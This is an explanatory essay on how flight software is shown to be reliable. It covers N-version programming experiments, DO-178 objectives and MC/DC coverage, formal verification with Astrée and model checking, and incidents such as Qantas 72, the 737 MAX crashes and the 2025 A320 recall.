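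Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that voting compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input. In their experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had often made both fail on the same input, and the UCLA group had not tested for this. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports an experiment led by David Eckhardt of NASA. That experiment also found that failures were not independent, using 20 programs from four universities written by a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics took part in it.

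The critics had a point, since the programs were only a few hundred lines long and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson themselves had warned that the result might not extend to other applications. But Eckhardt's result makes it hard to blame theirs on a careless method, and there is reason to expect the same elsewhere, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. As Littlewood explains, if one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never met.

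Voting still reduced failures. In the 1986 experiment, single programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, and groups of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about 0.0001% of cases, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They obtained 48 acceptable programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points, and changing the language or the model often made no difference. Taking a majority vote among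 three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

Experiments like these can expose dependence only when joint failures are fairly common. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers might conclude that the programs were independent and put the joint rate at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times too low. To rule out this error, they would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

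A backup that is simple enough to be perfect may offer a way round this. At Sizewell B, a much simpler hard-wired system backs up the 100,000 lines of protection software. Littlewood makes the worst-case assumption that a backup with any fault at all will fail whenever the software does. The chance that both fail is then the chance that the software fails multiplied by the chance that the backup is imperfect. If the software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail is one in a million per demand. This calculation still assumes that software failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, but that is more believable than assuming that the two systems fail independently. The 1 in 100 has to come from proof and expert judgement, because no test can show that a design is perfect.

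### Counting hours in service

Software that has already run for years in other equipment may have logged far more hours than any test could supply. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who wants to use an operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. By the rule of three, that would support a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

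They doubt that the client can use the rule. It applies only if the chance of failure stays constant, the logs contain every failure, and nothing left in memory from earlier runs affects the program's behaviour. Software that returns to a known starting state after each use, as many protection systems do, can meet the last condition, but an operating system that runs for months probably can't.

The new use must also produce inputs with exactly the same distribution as the old one. For example, some programs have a maintenance mode in which they stop doing their normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. The logs may not contain that combination. If it occurs occasionally in the new product, the program will occasionally fail, even though all the other inputs match.

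Unknown dependencies can also undermine the record. The developers of one program had deliberately tried to avoid using GPS, and they assured its assessors that the program didn't use it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Ladkin and Littlewood think statistical evaluation of safety software should be routine, but they know of very few cases where anyone has done it adequately.

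An airliner fleet comes closer to meeting these conditions than most products, since its aircraft do much the same thing every day. But if a fleet of 1,000 flew 10⁸ hours over its lifetime without a software failure, and nobody ever changed the software, the record would support a failure rate about thirty times higher than the target of one in a billion per hour. That record would be complete only when the last aircraft retired. The software might still have met the target from the first day. Littlewood insists that the statistics limit what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service, not how reliable it can be.

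## What did DO-178 require in place of exhaustive testing?

DO-178 sets objectives for how a manufacturer specifies, writes and checks its software, in place of exhaustive testing and a measured failure rate. Software that could do more harm has to meet more objectives.

A manufacturer may still propose exhaustive testing. The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) includes it among DO-178C's alternative methods, along with reliability models and service history. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) points out that DO-178C gives no figure for how much service history is enough.

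### Levels and objectives

Safety engineers first assign a program a level based on the worst thing that could happen if it went wrong. Software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic failure is Level A. Level E software cannot affect safety and has no objectives to meet. Using Windows is acceptable at Level E, according to *DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012), a set of slides from the avionics company Rockwell Collins.

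The table combines Rushby's counts for version B with those for version C in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Level | Worst failure | Objectives, version B | Objectives, version C | Met with independence, version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

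An objective states what the developers must achieve and leaves the method open. DO-178C suggests activities for each objective. A manufacturer may propose others, but EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* calls for applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

"With independence" means that people outside the development team do the checking. The top two levels, A and B, differ mostly in how many objectives require this. In version B, Level A has only one more objective than Level B, a test coverage rule called MC/DC. Version C adds another, for machine code that a compiler or similar tool inserts without any matching line in the program. Level A also requires independent checks for 33 objectives, compared with 21 for Level B.

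DO-178C reduced the number of objectives only for Level D. Developers no longer have to submit source code or detailed design requirements as evidence for Level D software, which makes it easier to use commercial products whose makers keep these secret.

### From an aircraft function to a test result

A thrust reverser, much simplified here, directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Opening it in flight could be catastrophic, so its control software is Level A. The system engineers therefore require that the reverser open only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust.

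The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, which describes the program's behaviour without saying how to achieve it. The program shall open the reverser when a sensor on either main wheel reports weight on that wheel and the pilot's lever is in the reverse position. Next comes a low-level requirement, detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Let A mean that the left wheel carries weight, B that the right wheel does, and C that the lever is in reverse. The program shall open the reverser if

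(A or B) and C

is true, and keep it closed otherwise. A programmer writes this as source code, and a compiler translates it into the instructions that the computer runs.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the checks along this chain. Reviewers compare each stage with the one before it. They also check, among other things, that the requirements are accurate, consistent with one another and possible to verify. Engineers keep trace data, a record that links each requirement to the code and tests that came from it. Version C requires these links to work in both directions, so that a line of code can also be traced back to the requirement behind it.

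Sometimes the software needs behaviour that the system requirements do not mention. For example, the wheel sensors might flicker at touchdown, so the team may decide that the software should wait until a signal has been steady for a tenth of a second. DO-178 calls such a requirement a derived requirement. The team must explain why it is needed and pass it to the safety engineers, who can consider whether the delay makes the landing run too long.

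Testers then write tests from the requirements. Some tests use normal inputs, and others use abnormal ones, such as readings from a broken wheel sensor. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that testers must not start from the code, because they would tend to accept whatever it did as correct and could not discover that a programmer had forgotten a requirement.

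Finally, engineers measure coverage by checking that every requirement has tests and recording which parts of the code those tests ran. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

### Why code without a requirement is a defect

If the coverage record shows a block of code that no test ran, the testers may have missed a case, someone may have failed to write down a requirement, or the code may not belong in the program. Writing a test just to run the block would complete the record without identifying the cause.

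In DO-178C, extraneous code is code that got into the program by mistake and traces to no requirement. Developers must normally remove it, even if it appears to work. They may leave it in the source files only if they can show that it is absent from the program that runs on the aircraft and will not get into later releases.

A programmer might leave in a command that opens the thrust reverser for maintenance staff. If no requirement mentions the command, the safety engineers will not have considered what would happen if something triggered it in flight, and no test based on the requirements will try it. The program could then pass every test, which would show that it does what it should but not that it does nothing else.

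If the same tests have also run all the code, there are fewer places where a hidden function could remain. One could still exist in code that the tests ran if its harmful effect appears only with other inputs. Code that seems unreachable is also a risk because, as Rushby notes, experience has shown that the program may reach it in circumstances the requirements did not anticipate.

Developers may keep code they have deliberately switched off, such as code for an option on another aircraft model. This code must trace to a requirement, and developers must provide a way to prevent the program from activating it by accident.

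### How MC/DC works

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. A decision is a logical expression such as (A or B) and C, and A, B and C are its conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Three conditions allow 2³ = 8 combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | A: left wheel | B: right wheel | C: lever | Reverser opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
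| 1 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | False | True | No |
| 3 | False | True | True | Yes |
| 4 | True | False | False | No |

Only A changes between tests 1 and 2, and the outcome changes too. The same is true of B between tests 2 and 3, and of C between tests 1 and 4.

Weaker kinds of coverage can miss serious mistakes. Suppose a tester tries only two cases, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. The decision and each condition are then true once and false once. But if the programmer had forgotten the wheel sensors and written just "C", moving the lever in flight would open the reverser. That code would pass both of these tests but fail Test 2.

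A decision with n conditions that can vary independently has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false values, while MC/DC generally requires at least n + 1 tests. With 20 conditions, there are 1,048,576 combinations, but 21 tests can be enough.

Decisions of that size occur in practice. Hayhurst and her colleagues give counts for Level A software in five pieces of equipment from two aircraft models. Of about 20,000 logical expressions, 81% had a single condition, so MC/DC required only trying both outcomes. But 42 had 16 or more conditions, and two had at least 36. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, while the 37 tests that MC/DC might require would take less than half a second.

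Fewer tests are needed because most combinations are left out. In the reverser example, the four tests omit half of them, including the one in which both wheels carry weight and the lever is in reverse. If the programmer had written an "or" that is true only when exactly one wheel carries weight, all four tests would still pass and coverage would be complete. The reverser would then stay shut in an ordinary landing with both wheels on the runway. A competent tester would try an ordinary landing anyway, because the requirement covers it. DO-178 therefore has testers draw their tests from the requirements and use coverage only to check those tests.

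MC/DC also considers each decision separately, so a few dozen tests may cover every branch of a program while following hardly any of the paths through it. It doesn't require testers to try particular numbers, so the tests can miss a "more than" that should have been "at least", a mistake that shows only when the reading equals the limit. It also doesn't cover values left in memory or timing differences between computers, such as those behind the AFTI/F-16's trouble on flight 44.

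### What the rule is for, and what it finds

Rushby distinguishes three purposes that MC/DC can serve. The obvious one is to test the code thoroughly. The second is to force people to write detailed requirements, because tests drawn from vague requirements will not exercise every condition in the code. The third is to expose code that the tests cannot reach.

These purposes matter when a manufacturer wants to use a different method. DO-178 allows this if the method satisfies the "intent" of an objective, but for most objectives in version B nobody had written the intent down. A tool that generated tests directly from the code might exercise that code just as thoroughly, but it would not make the requirements more detailed, and it might run extraneous code without anyone asking why it was there.

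In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. According to Moy and Ledinot, projects under DO-178B can spend up to seven times as much on verification overall as on other development work.

Critics also said the rule found few important errors, but companies rarely publish the test results that would show whether this is true. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) therefore tried the rule on about 6,000 lines of software that controlled which way a scientific satellite pointed. They first tested the software against its specification, then measured coverage and added tests to fill the gaps.

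Much of the code that the original tests had missed handled errors, such as a failed sensor. Most of the additional tests showed that the software worked, but some revealed faults. For instance, the program crashed when one of the satellite's magnetometers gave a bad value.

Testing had missed another fault because its effect was small. An early version of the program had recorded the state of the satellite's solar panels as 0 or 1. The programmers later gave each of the four panels its own bit, but parts of the code still checked for a value of 1. After the panels opened, the program kept using the figures for how the satellite turns with its panels folded. These were so close to the figures for open panels that the simulations had looked normal.

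The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that it was worthwhile and that weaker coverage would not have been enough. Their evidence supports measuring coverage more strongly than it supports MC/DC in particular. The one problem that only MC/DC exposed would have done no damage, and the weaker rule used at Level B could also have found the fault with the solar panels. Only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition, so the two rules usually required the same tests. Dupuy and Leveson stress that this was a single case.

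### Who does the checking

Someone must confirm that a manufacturer has met all these objectives. In the United States, Designated Engineering Representatives do much of this work. They are engineers who work for the manufacturers but have FAA approval. They follow a project from start to finish and hold formal reviews at set stages.

A representative who finds a serious problem may have to delay a product their employer depends on for income. Rushby acknowledges that this arrangement may look like a "fox guarding the henhouse". DO-178's rules on independence don't remove this conflict of interest, because they require checkers to be independent of the development team but not of the company.

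Rushby says the arrangement has advantages, because employees can know their system better than outside reviewers and the FAA can put far more people on the work. An engineer who has worked on similar systems for years might notice a missing requirement that a visiting official who sees a sample of the documents could overlook. Rushby is more worried about recent outsourcing to companies whose representatives are outside consultants and may lack this knowledge.

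Both arguments are plausible, but neither is supported by figures. The benefit of close knowledge also depends on the engineer being free to report what they find. Either way, individual reviewers seem to matter a good deal. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) mention that manufacturers notice differences between assessors, and suggest that one cause is that it is hard to work out why DO-178 includes some of its objectives.

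### How can more checking buy a lower failure rate?

The FAA limits the probability of failures, while DO-178's objectives concern whether the software is correct. A catastrophic failure must be about 10,000 times rarer than a major one. The corresponding step for software, from Level C to Level A, adds nine objectives and 25 independent checks in DO-178C. Nobody derived these numbers from the probabilities, and according to Cofer's slides, DO-178B gives no explicit rationale for the levels.

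Holloway and Graydon, two NASA researchers, tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C. They found that the reasoning depends on the safety analysis done outside the standard. If that analysis has put everything needed for safety into the requirements, software that meets them is safe enough. This explains why regulators would accept evidence of correctness, but not why a particular amount of evidence should correspond to one failure in a billion hours.

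*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by Graydon and Holloway, describes a model in which each requirement of a standard acts as a filter that may catch faults the others miss, so adding requirements should leave fewer faults. If the failure rate is proportional to the number of faults left, and the nine additional objectives account for the whole improvement, each would need to remove almost two-thirds of the faults that reach it to make failures 10,000 times rarer. Independent checks would help, though reviewers may overlook the same things, just as programmers working separately made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

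The committee that wrote the guidance could not settle the matter either. Cofer describes it as open to anyone who attended, with consensus meaning "I can live with it." Its members had planned to write down the reason for each objective early on, which would have helped resolve their disputes, but according to Pothon they finished that text too late. Holloway and Graydon report that members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but did not agree on the reasons for them, and agreed least on which levels each should apply to.

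Rushby says the question has received little attention. He favours the answer that additional evidence makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous faults at all.

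## Did formal verification bring exhaustive checking back?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property for all inputs. It can cover every case, whereas testers have to choose a sample, but only for properties that somebody has written down. A supplement to DO-178C lets manufacturers submit some proofs instead of tests.

### Covering every state without listing them

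To explore every reachable state, a model checker needs a precise model of the states a program can be in and how it moves between them. It also needs a property to check, such as "the thrust reverser is never open in the air". Some model checkers store the states they reach one at a time and run out of memory on large models. Symbolic model checkers instead store formulas that each describe a set of states.

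Take the thrust reverser again. Suppose that a designer, worried about flickering wheel sensors, decides that an open reverser should stay open until the pilot moves the lever out of reverse. The program now opens the reverser, or keeps it open, if

lever in reverse and (on the ground or already open)

is true. Suppose also that the model holds 100 yes/no facts, these three and 97 others that don't affect the reverser and can take any values. That makes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. The checker starts with a formula for the starting states and repeatedly adds the states that can follow.

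| Steps taken | States reached so far | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reverser closed | 1/2 |
| 1 | Closed, or open with the lever in reverse and the aircraft on the ground | 5/8 |
| 2 | Closed, or open with the lever in reverse | 3/4 |
| 3 | No new states | 3/4 |

The third step adds no new states, so the checker has found every reachable one. There are about 9.5 × 10²⁹ of them, but the formulas mention only three of the hundred facts. In some of these states, the reverser is open in the air, so the property is false. The checker can produce a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to such a state. Here, the pilot selects reverse after touchdown, the reverser opens, and the aircraft bounces.

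The formulas aren't always this short. *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, by Miller of Rockwell Collins, recommends symbolic checkers for logic made up of yes/no values, short lists of options and small whole numbers.

Engineers can often get a program into that form by abstraction, which means leaving out detail. If a program uses airspeed only to decide whether it is above 170 knots, the model can store a yes or no instead of a 32-bit number, which reduces 4.3 billion values to two. The model must still allow everything the program can do, so that any property that always holds in the model also holds in the program. It may also allow things that could never happen, such as an airspeed that crosses 170 knots in every cycle. If the checker reports a counterexample that depends on one of these, the engineers have to put some detail back.

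### Airbus and run-time errors

Airbus wanted proofs about finished code rather than design models, so it turned to abstract interpretation. For each point in a program, a tool using this method computes a range that includes every value a variable can have there. If the range for x is 1 to 10, dividing by x is always safe. If the range is 0 to 10, the tool raises an alarm because x could be zero. The alarm may be false, since the range can include values that never occur. But if the tool raises no alarms, the program has none of the errors the tool checks for.

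Astrée, which the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in 2001, applies this method to programs written in C. It checks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a list, or calculating a number too large to store. In November 2003, Astrée took 80 minutes to prove that the 132,000 lines of the A340 airliner's primary flight control software had no such errors, according to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. Airbus began using Astrée on software for the A380 before that aircraft first flew in April 2005.

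False alarms took more work to eliminate on another Airbus control program, of about 200,000 lines. Souyris and Delmas report in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the first run produced 467 alarms and that changing the tool's settings reduced them to 327. Many of the rest came from a function that divided by the gap between neighbouring entries in a table. The gap was never zero, but Astrée had not kept track of which entries were neighbours. When the engineers set it to analyse each position in the table separately, only 11 alarms remained. At least one was genuine, though fairly harmless, since it concerned a number conversion whose result the C standard leaves to the compiler. The engineers eventually eliminated all the false alarms.

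The proof also relies on facts that the engineers supply. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris describe giving the tool a range for every input and a limit of 3.6 million cycles, or ten hours if each cycle lasts 10 milliseconds. The proof does not cover a sensor reading outside its stated range. A program without run-time errors can also still be unsafe, as Souyris and Delmas acknowledge. For example, the program could do all its arithmetic without error and still move the wrong control surface.

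### Model checking at Rockwell Collins

Rockwell Collins used model checking to look for mistakes in what a program does. The company and the University of Minnesota built tools that translated engineers' design diagrams into models for a checker. The engineers already generated flight code from such diagrams, so nobody had to write a separate model by hand and keep it up to date.

One of the largest applications was the ADGS-2100, a cockpit display system for airliners. Its window manager decides which information appears on which screen, and must move the most important information to a working screen if a component fails. The engineers analysed the window manager's five main components separately. The smallest had 9.8 × 10⁹ reachable states and the largest 1.5 × 10³⁷. At a billion states a second, visiting every state of the largest would take about 5 × 10²⁰ years. The checker took five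 seconds to find a counterexample to a requirement to keep as many screens running as the available graphics processors allowed.

The company's accounts disagree on how many properties its engineers checked. Miller gives 563, Rockwell Collins' 2012 slides *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* give 573, and an article by Cofer, Whalen and Miller gives 593. All three say the engineers found and corrected 98 errors in early versions of the design. By the end of the project, the developers were rechecking the properties after every design change.

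None of these accounts estimates how many of the 98 errors testing would have caught. Miller does report the engineers' opinion for another product, the FCS 5000 flight control system for business and regional jets. The model checker found 17 errors in an early version of the logic that selects flight modes, and the engineers thought that tests and reviews could have missed 13 of them and would probably have missed one more.

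The US Air Force paid for a project, CerTA FCS, that compared testing with model checking. Both methods were applied to the redundancy manager of an unmanned aircraft, which compares three copies of each sensor to determine which are reliable. A Lockheed Martin team did the testing and a Rockwell Collins team did the model checking. The teams worked from the same requirements and communicated only through one Lockheed Martin engineer. The table gives the model-checking results from *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems* (Storm, 2009).

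| Component | Reachable states | Properties checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor voting | 6.0 × 10¹³ | 48 | 5 |
| Failure processing | 2.1 × 10⁴ | 6 | 3 |
| Reset manager | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 8 | 4 |

The testers found no errors, although they did 60% of the two teams' combined work and the model-checking team did 40%. Storm's breakdown of the hours leaves out one-off work, and Miller says Rockwell Collins had to extend its translation tools for the project. But the model-checking hours include diagnosing and fixing errors, which the testers did not have to do because they found none.

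The count of twelve errors found by model checking and none by testing makes testing look worse than it is. Storm's main explanation is that the testers did not run a comprehensive programme. Lockheed Martin graded six of the errors for severity and judged that none could affect the safety of flight. Two others led to changes in the requirements, one was redundant, and three concerned requirements that the demonstration software did not yet implement. Storm expects that full testing would have found three of the six graded errors. Many of the errors involved intermittent failures, nearly simultaneous failures or unusual sequences of failures, which are hard to reproduce in system tests. Before flight 44, the AFTI/F-16's designers had dismissed simultaneous failures as impossible, so model checking seems most useful for cases that engineers would not think to try.

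### When a proof may replace a test

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, explains how manufacturers can use proofs as certification evidence. Its drafting group included engineers from Airbus, Rockwell Collins and the tool company AdaCore, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). Kelly Hayhurst of NASA, the lead author of the MC/DC tutorial, was one of the group's two chairs. In *AC 20 115D*, the FAA tells applicants to satisfy the supplement's objectives, where they apply, along with those of DO-178C.

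Moy and Ledinot explain that a proof can replace tests with both normal and abnormal inputs. Measuring how much code the tests ran no longer makes sense if a proof has replaced them, so DO-333 requires four other checks:

- Engineers must verify every requirement completely and justify every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of a sensor.
- They must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output.
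- They must show that the code has no unintended connections between inputs and outputs.
- They must look for code that has no requirement by reviewing the program or by some other non-formal analysis, because no practical proof tool can find all of it.

The aircraft runs compiled code, so a manufacturer that proves something about the source code must also show that it still holds for the compiled code. The proof tool must be sound, meaning it never misses an error of the kind it is meant to rule out. The manufacturer must also have the tool qualified, which requires evidence that it can be trusted. NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* notes that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified. The agency therefore paid Rockwell Collins to carry out a simulated qualification of the Kind 2 model checker between 2014 and 2016. In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model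 checking and abstract interpretation to one flight guidance system to show what evidence each could provide.

Airbus began replacing tests with proofs under DO-178B, after getting regulators to accept this as an alternative method. It used proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M, a military transport. For each small function, an engineer writes in logical notation what will be true of the function's inputs and what must then be true of its outputs. Once the code is written, a tool tries to prove that the outputs meet those requirements for all such inputs. Moy, Ledinot and their co-authors, one of them from Airbus, say this takes less effort overall than testing each function, partly because it makes later changes easier to check. Airbus still tests how the functions work together, how fast they run and how they behave on the real hardware.

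Engineers at Dassault Aviation tried proofs on flight control software for Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. They wanted to know whether abnormal inputs could violate any of a few hundred conditions that the software relied on. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of these conditions, and the engineers used theorem provers for the rest. Dassault could not say whether this was cheaper than testing, because it had previously settled such questions by human analysis.

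### What the proofs leave out

Miller writes that in most industrial systems, as in the AFTI/F-16's computers, the parts communicate without being synchronized. He adds that formal verification seemed limited to the individual parts or to some aspects of the whole. To prevent the failure on flight 44, engineers would have needed a model that included the timing differences and the sensor noise, because proving each computer's program correct would not have been enough.

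Real-number arithmetic is also difficult to verify. Computers store most real numbers approximately, in a format called floating point, and the rounding errors can build up. In the second phase of CerTA FCS, engineers checked the program that calculates commands for an unmanned aircraft's six control surfaces, using 32 floating-point inputs and a table of 18 more. The checker could not handle floating-point numbers, so the engineers converted them to whole numbers, losing some precision. They found five errors, and could use simulation to confirm whether an error also existed in the original design. But a property that held in the converted model might still fail in the original, so the check could find errors but could not prove the original design free of them. Astrée accounts for rounding, but it checks for run-time errors, not whether a command is the right one. Trained neural networks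 also consist largely of floating-point arithmetic.

Someone also has to choose the properties. Storm asks, "Do the properties adequately characterize the system?" A model checker cannot answer this, however many properties it verifies. It can also prove that a program meets a mistaken requirement as readily as a correct one. For example, it could prove that a program always meets the original thrust reverser requirement, which lets the reverser open with one main wheel still in the air. Whether opening it then is safe depends on how the aircraft handles.

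### Could AI make proofs cheaper?

Proofs used to take a great deal of work. In 1993 and 1994, Rockwell Collins and the research institute SRI International verified 11 instructions of a processor called the AAMP5. This took about 3,390 hours, or 308 hours per instruction. A later, simpler design took about 38 hours per instruction. Miller attributes the drop partly to the design being easier to verify, and partly to reusing earlier work and having the designers write the specifications themselves.

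AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks step by step. The checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so engineers don't have to trust the AI's reasoning. But on the AAMP5 project, the proofs took only about 800 hours, so having an AI write them all would have saved about a quarter of the time. Two-thirds of the time went into writing and reviewing formal descriptions of what the processor should do and how it worked.

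AI could draft those descriptions too, but engineers would still have to check that they were right, because a valid proof from a wrong description would pass the checker. Writing the descriptions also helped find errors. The AAMP5 team found two real ones while working out exactly what the instructions were supposed to do, and the proofs then exposed two more that the company had planted to test the method.

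## How safe has certified flight software been, and why?

In the July 2012 revision of his paper on certification, Rushby wrote that no investigation had blamed a software error for a crash in passenger service, among airlines and in airspace run to the standards of North America and Western Europe. Software had also prevented many crashes. Accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground or a mountain caused half of all aviation deaths until software-based warning systems largely eliminated them.

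Rushby also cites less serious events: an upset to a Boeing 777 near Perth and a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340, both in 2005. He calls some of the flaws egregious and wonders how they got through DO-178B. He concludes from the incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight software failures came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents, describes widespread agreement that requirements are usually the cause.

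This pattern comes from a selective set of cases. Manufacturers don't publish their internal data, so outsiders usually learn of a fault only after it has caused an incident. A coding error that engineers correct before it does harm may never become public. The ATSB noted in 2011 that nobody had systematically evaluated how often software design problems contribute to flight control incidents.

### Qantas flight 72

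On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The flight control computers commanded the dive for less than two seconds, but almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown against the ceiling. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The aircraft had three units that measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. One of them had begun to send brief false values, or spikes. The computers compared all three readings and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds, then took a fresh reading to avoid relying on old data for long. If another spike arrived at that moment, they could accept it as valid. This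 happened on flight 72, and the computers pushed the nose down to correct a high angle of attack that did not exist.

The software followed its requirements, but they were wrong. Airbus had written them to fix an earlier flaw. The first version of the rule, from the Airbus A320, stored no earlier value. In December 1991, a test flight showed that it could reject a correct reading when the other two were briefly wrong together. Airbus redesigned the rule, added the 1.2-second memory, and repeated its reviews, simulations and tests, none of which revealed the new flaw. Littlewood saw this danger in relying on a program's record from before its last fix.

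According to the ATSB, safety analysts had foreseen a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but thought it could happen only if two units sent wrong data at once. They put the probability of that below 10⁻⁹ per hour. They had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the rule could handle them. The unit's supplier had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure, and Airbus had never seen more than a very few on one flight.

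A test with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart would have taken a few seconds and might have exposed the flaw. But Airbus told the ATSB that it was not practical to test every type and combination of inputs. More hours of ordinary flying would hardly have helped, because units of this model are known to have failed this way only three times in over 128 million hours. A model checker that allowed the unit to send any sequence of values could probably have found the problem, if someone had specified that one faulty unit must never be able to force the nose down.

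The software met the regulator's standard even with the flaw. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and this was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours. That rate, about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, is within the 10⁻⁷ allowed for a hazardous failure, though Airbus's own target for this failure had been 10⁻⁹. But one event is weak evidence about a rate. The calculation behind the rule of three, adjusted for one failure, gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is above the regulator's limit.

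### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. If the angle rose too far while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to lower the nose. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On both flights, that sensor gave a false high reading, so MCAS lowered the nose. It could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

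MCAS did what its requirements called for. Boeing had assessed an unwanted activation in normal flight as only a major failure, because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that Boeing had moved the stabiliser in a simulator to see how pilots would respond, but had not simulated the faulty sensor. Its test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that the same false reading set off on the real flights.

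Further tests of the code against its requirements would have passed. Boeing needed to test the requirements themselves, for example by having ordinary airline crews face a failed sensor and all the resulting alerts in a simulator. That single scenario might well have exposed the mistake. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each high reading.

The crashes also weakened the case for letting manufacturers' employees do much of the FAA's checking. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) concludes that delegated regulation is vulnerable to distortion by the companies it oversees. Rushby valued those employees' close knowledge of their systems, but in the case of MCAS, someone needed to challenge the company's beliefs about pilots.

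### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The plane lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025). The French investigation agency BEA reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the event lasted four to five seconds. It thinks the drop probably happened as control switched between two of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons.

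Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. As many as 6,000 aircraft might need a fix, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before carrying passengers again. EASA wrote in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

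A single high-energy particle can turn a 0 in a computer's memory into a 1, but software can protect against this hardware event. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes keeping three copies of every critical value in the A380's landing gear software, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, notes that regulators had published guidance on the problem years earlier. He guesses that the A320's new software, version L104, contained a new function that lacked this kind of protection and that no other computer cross-checked.

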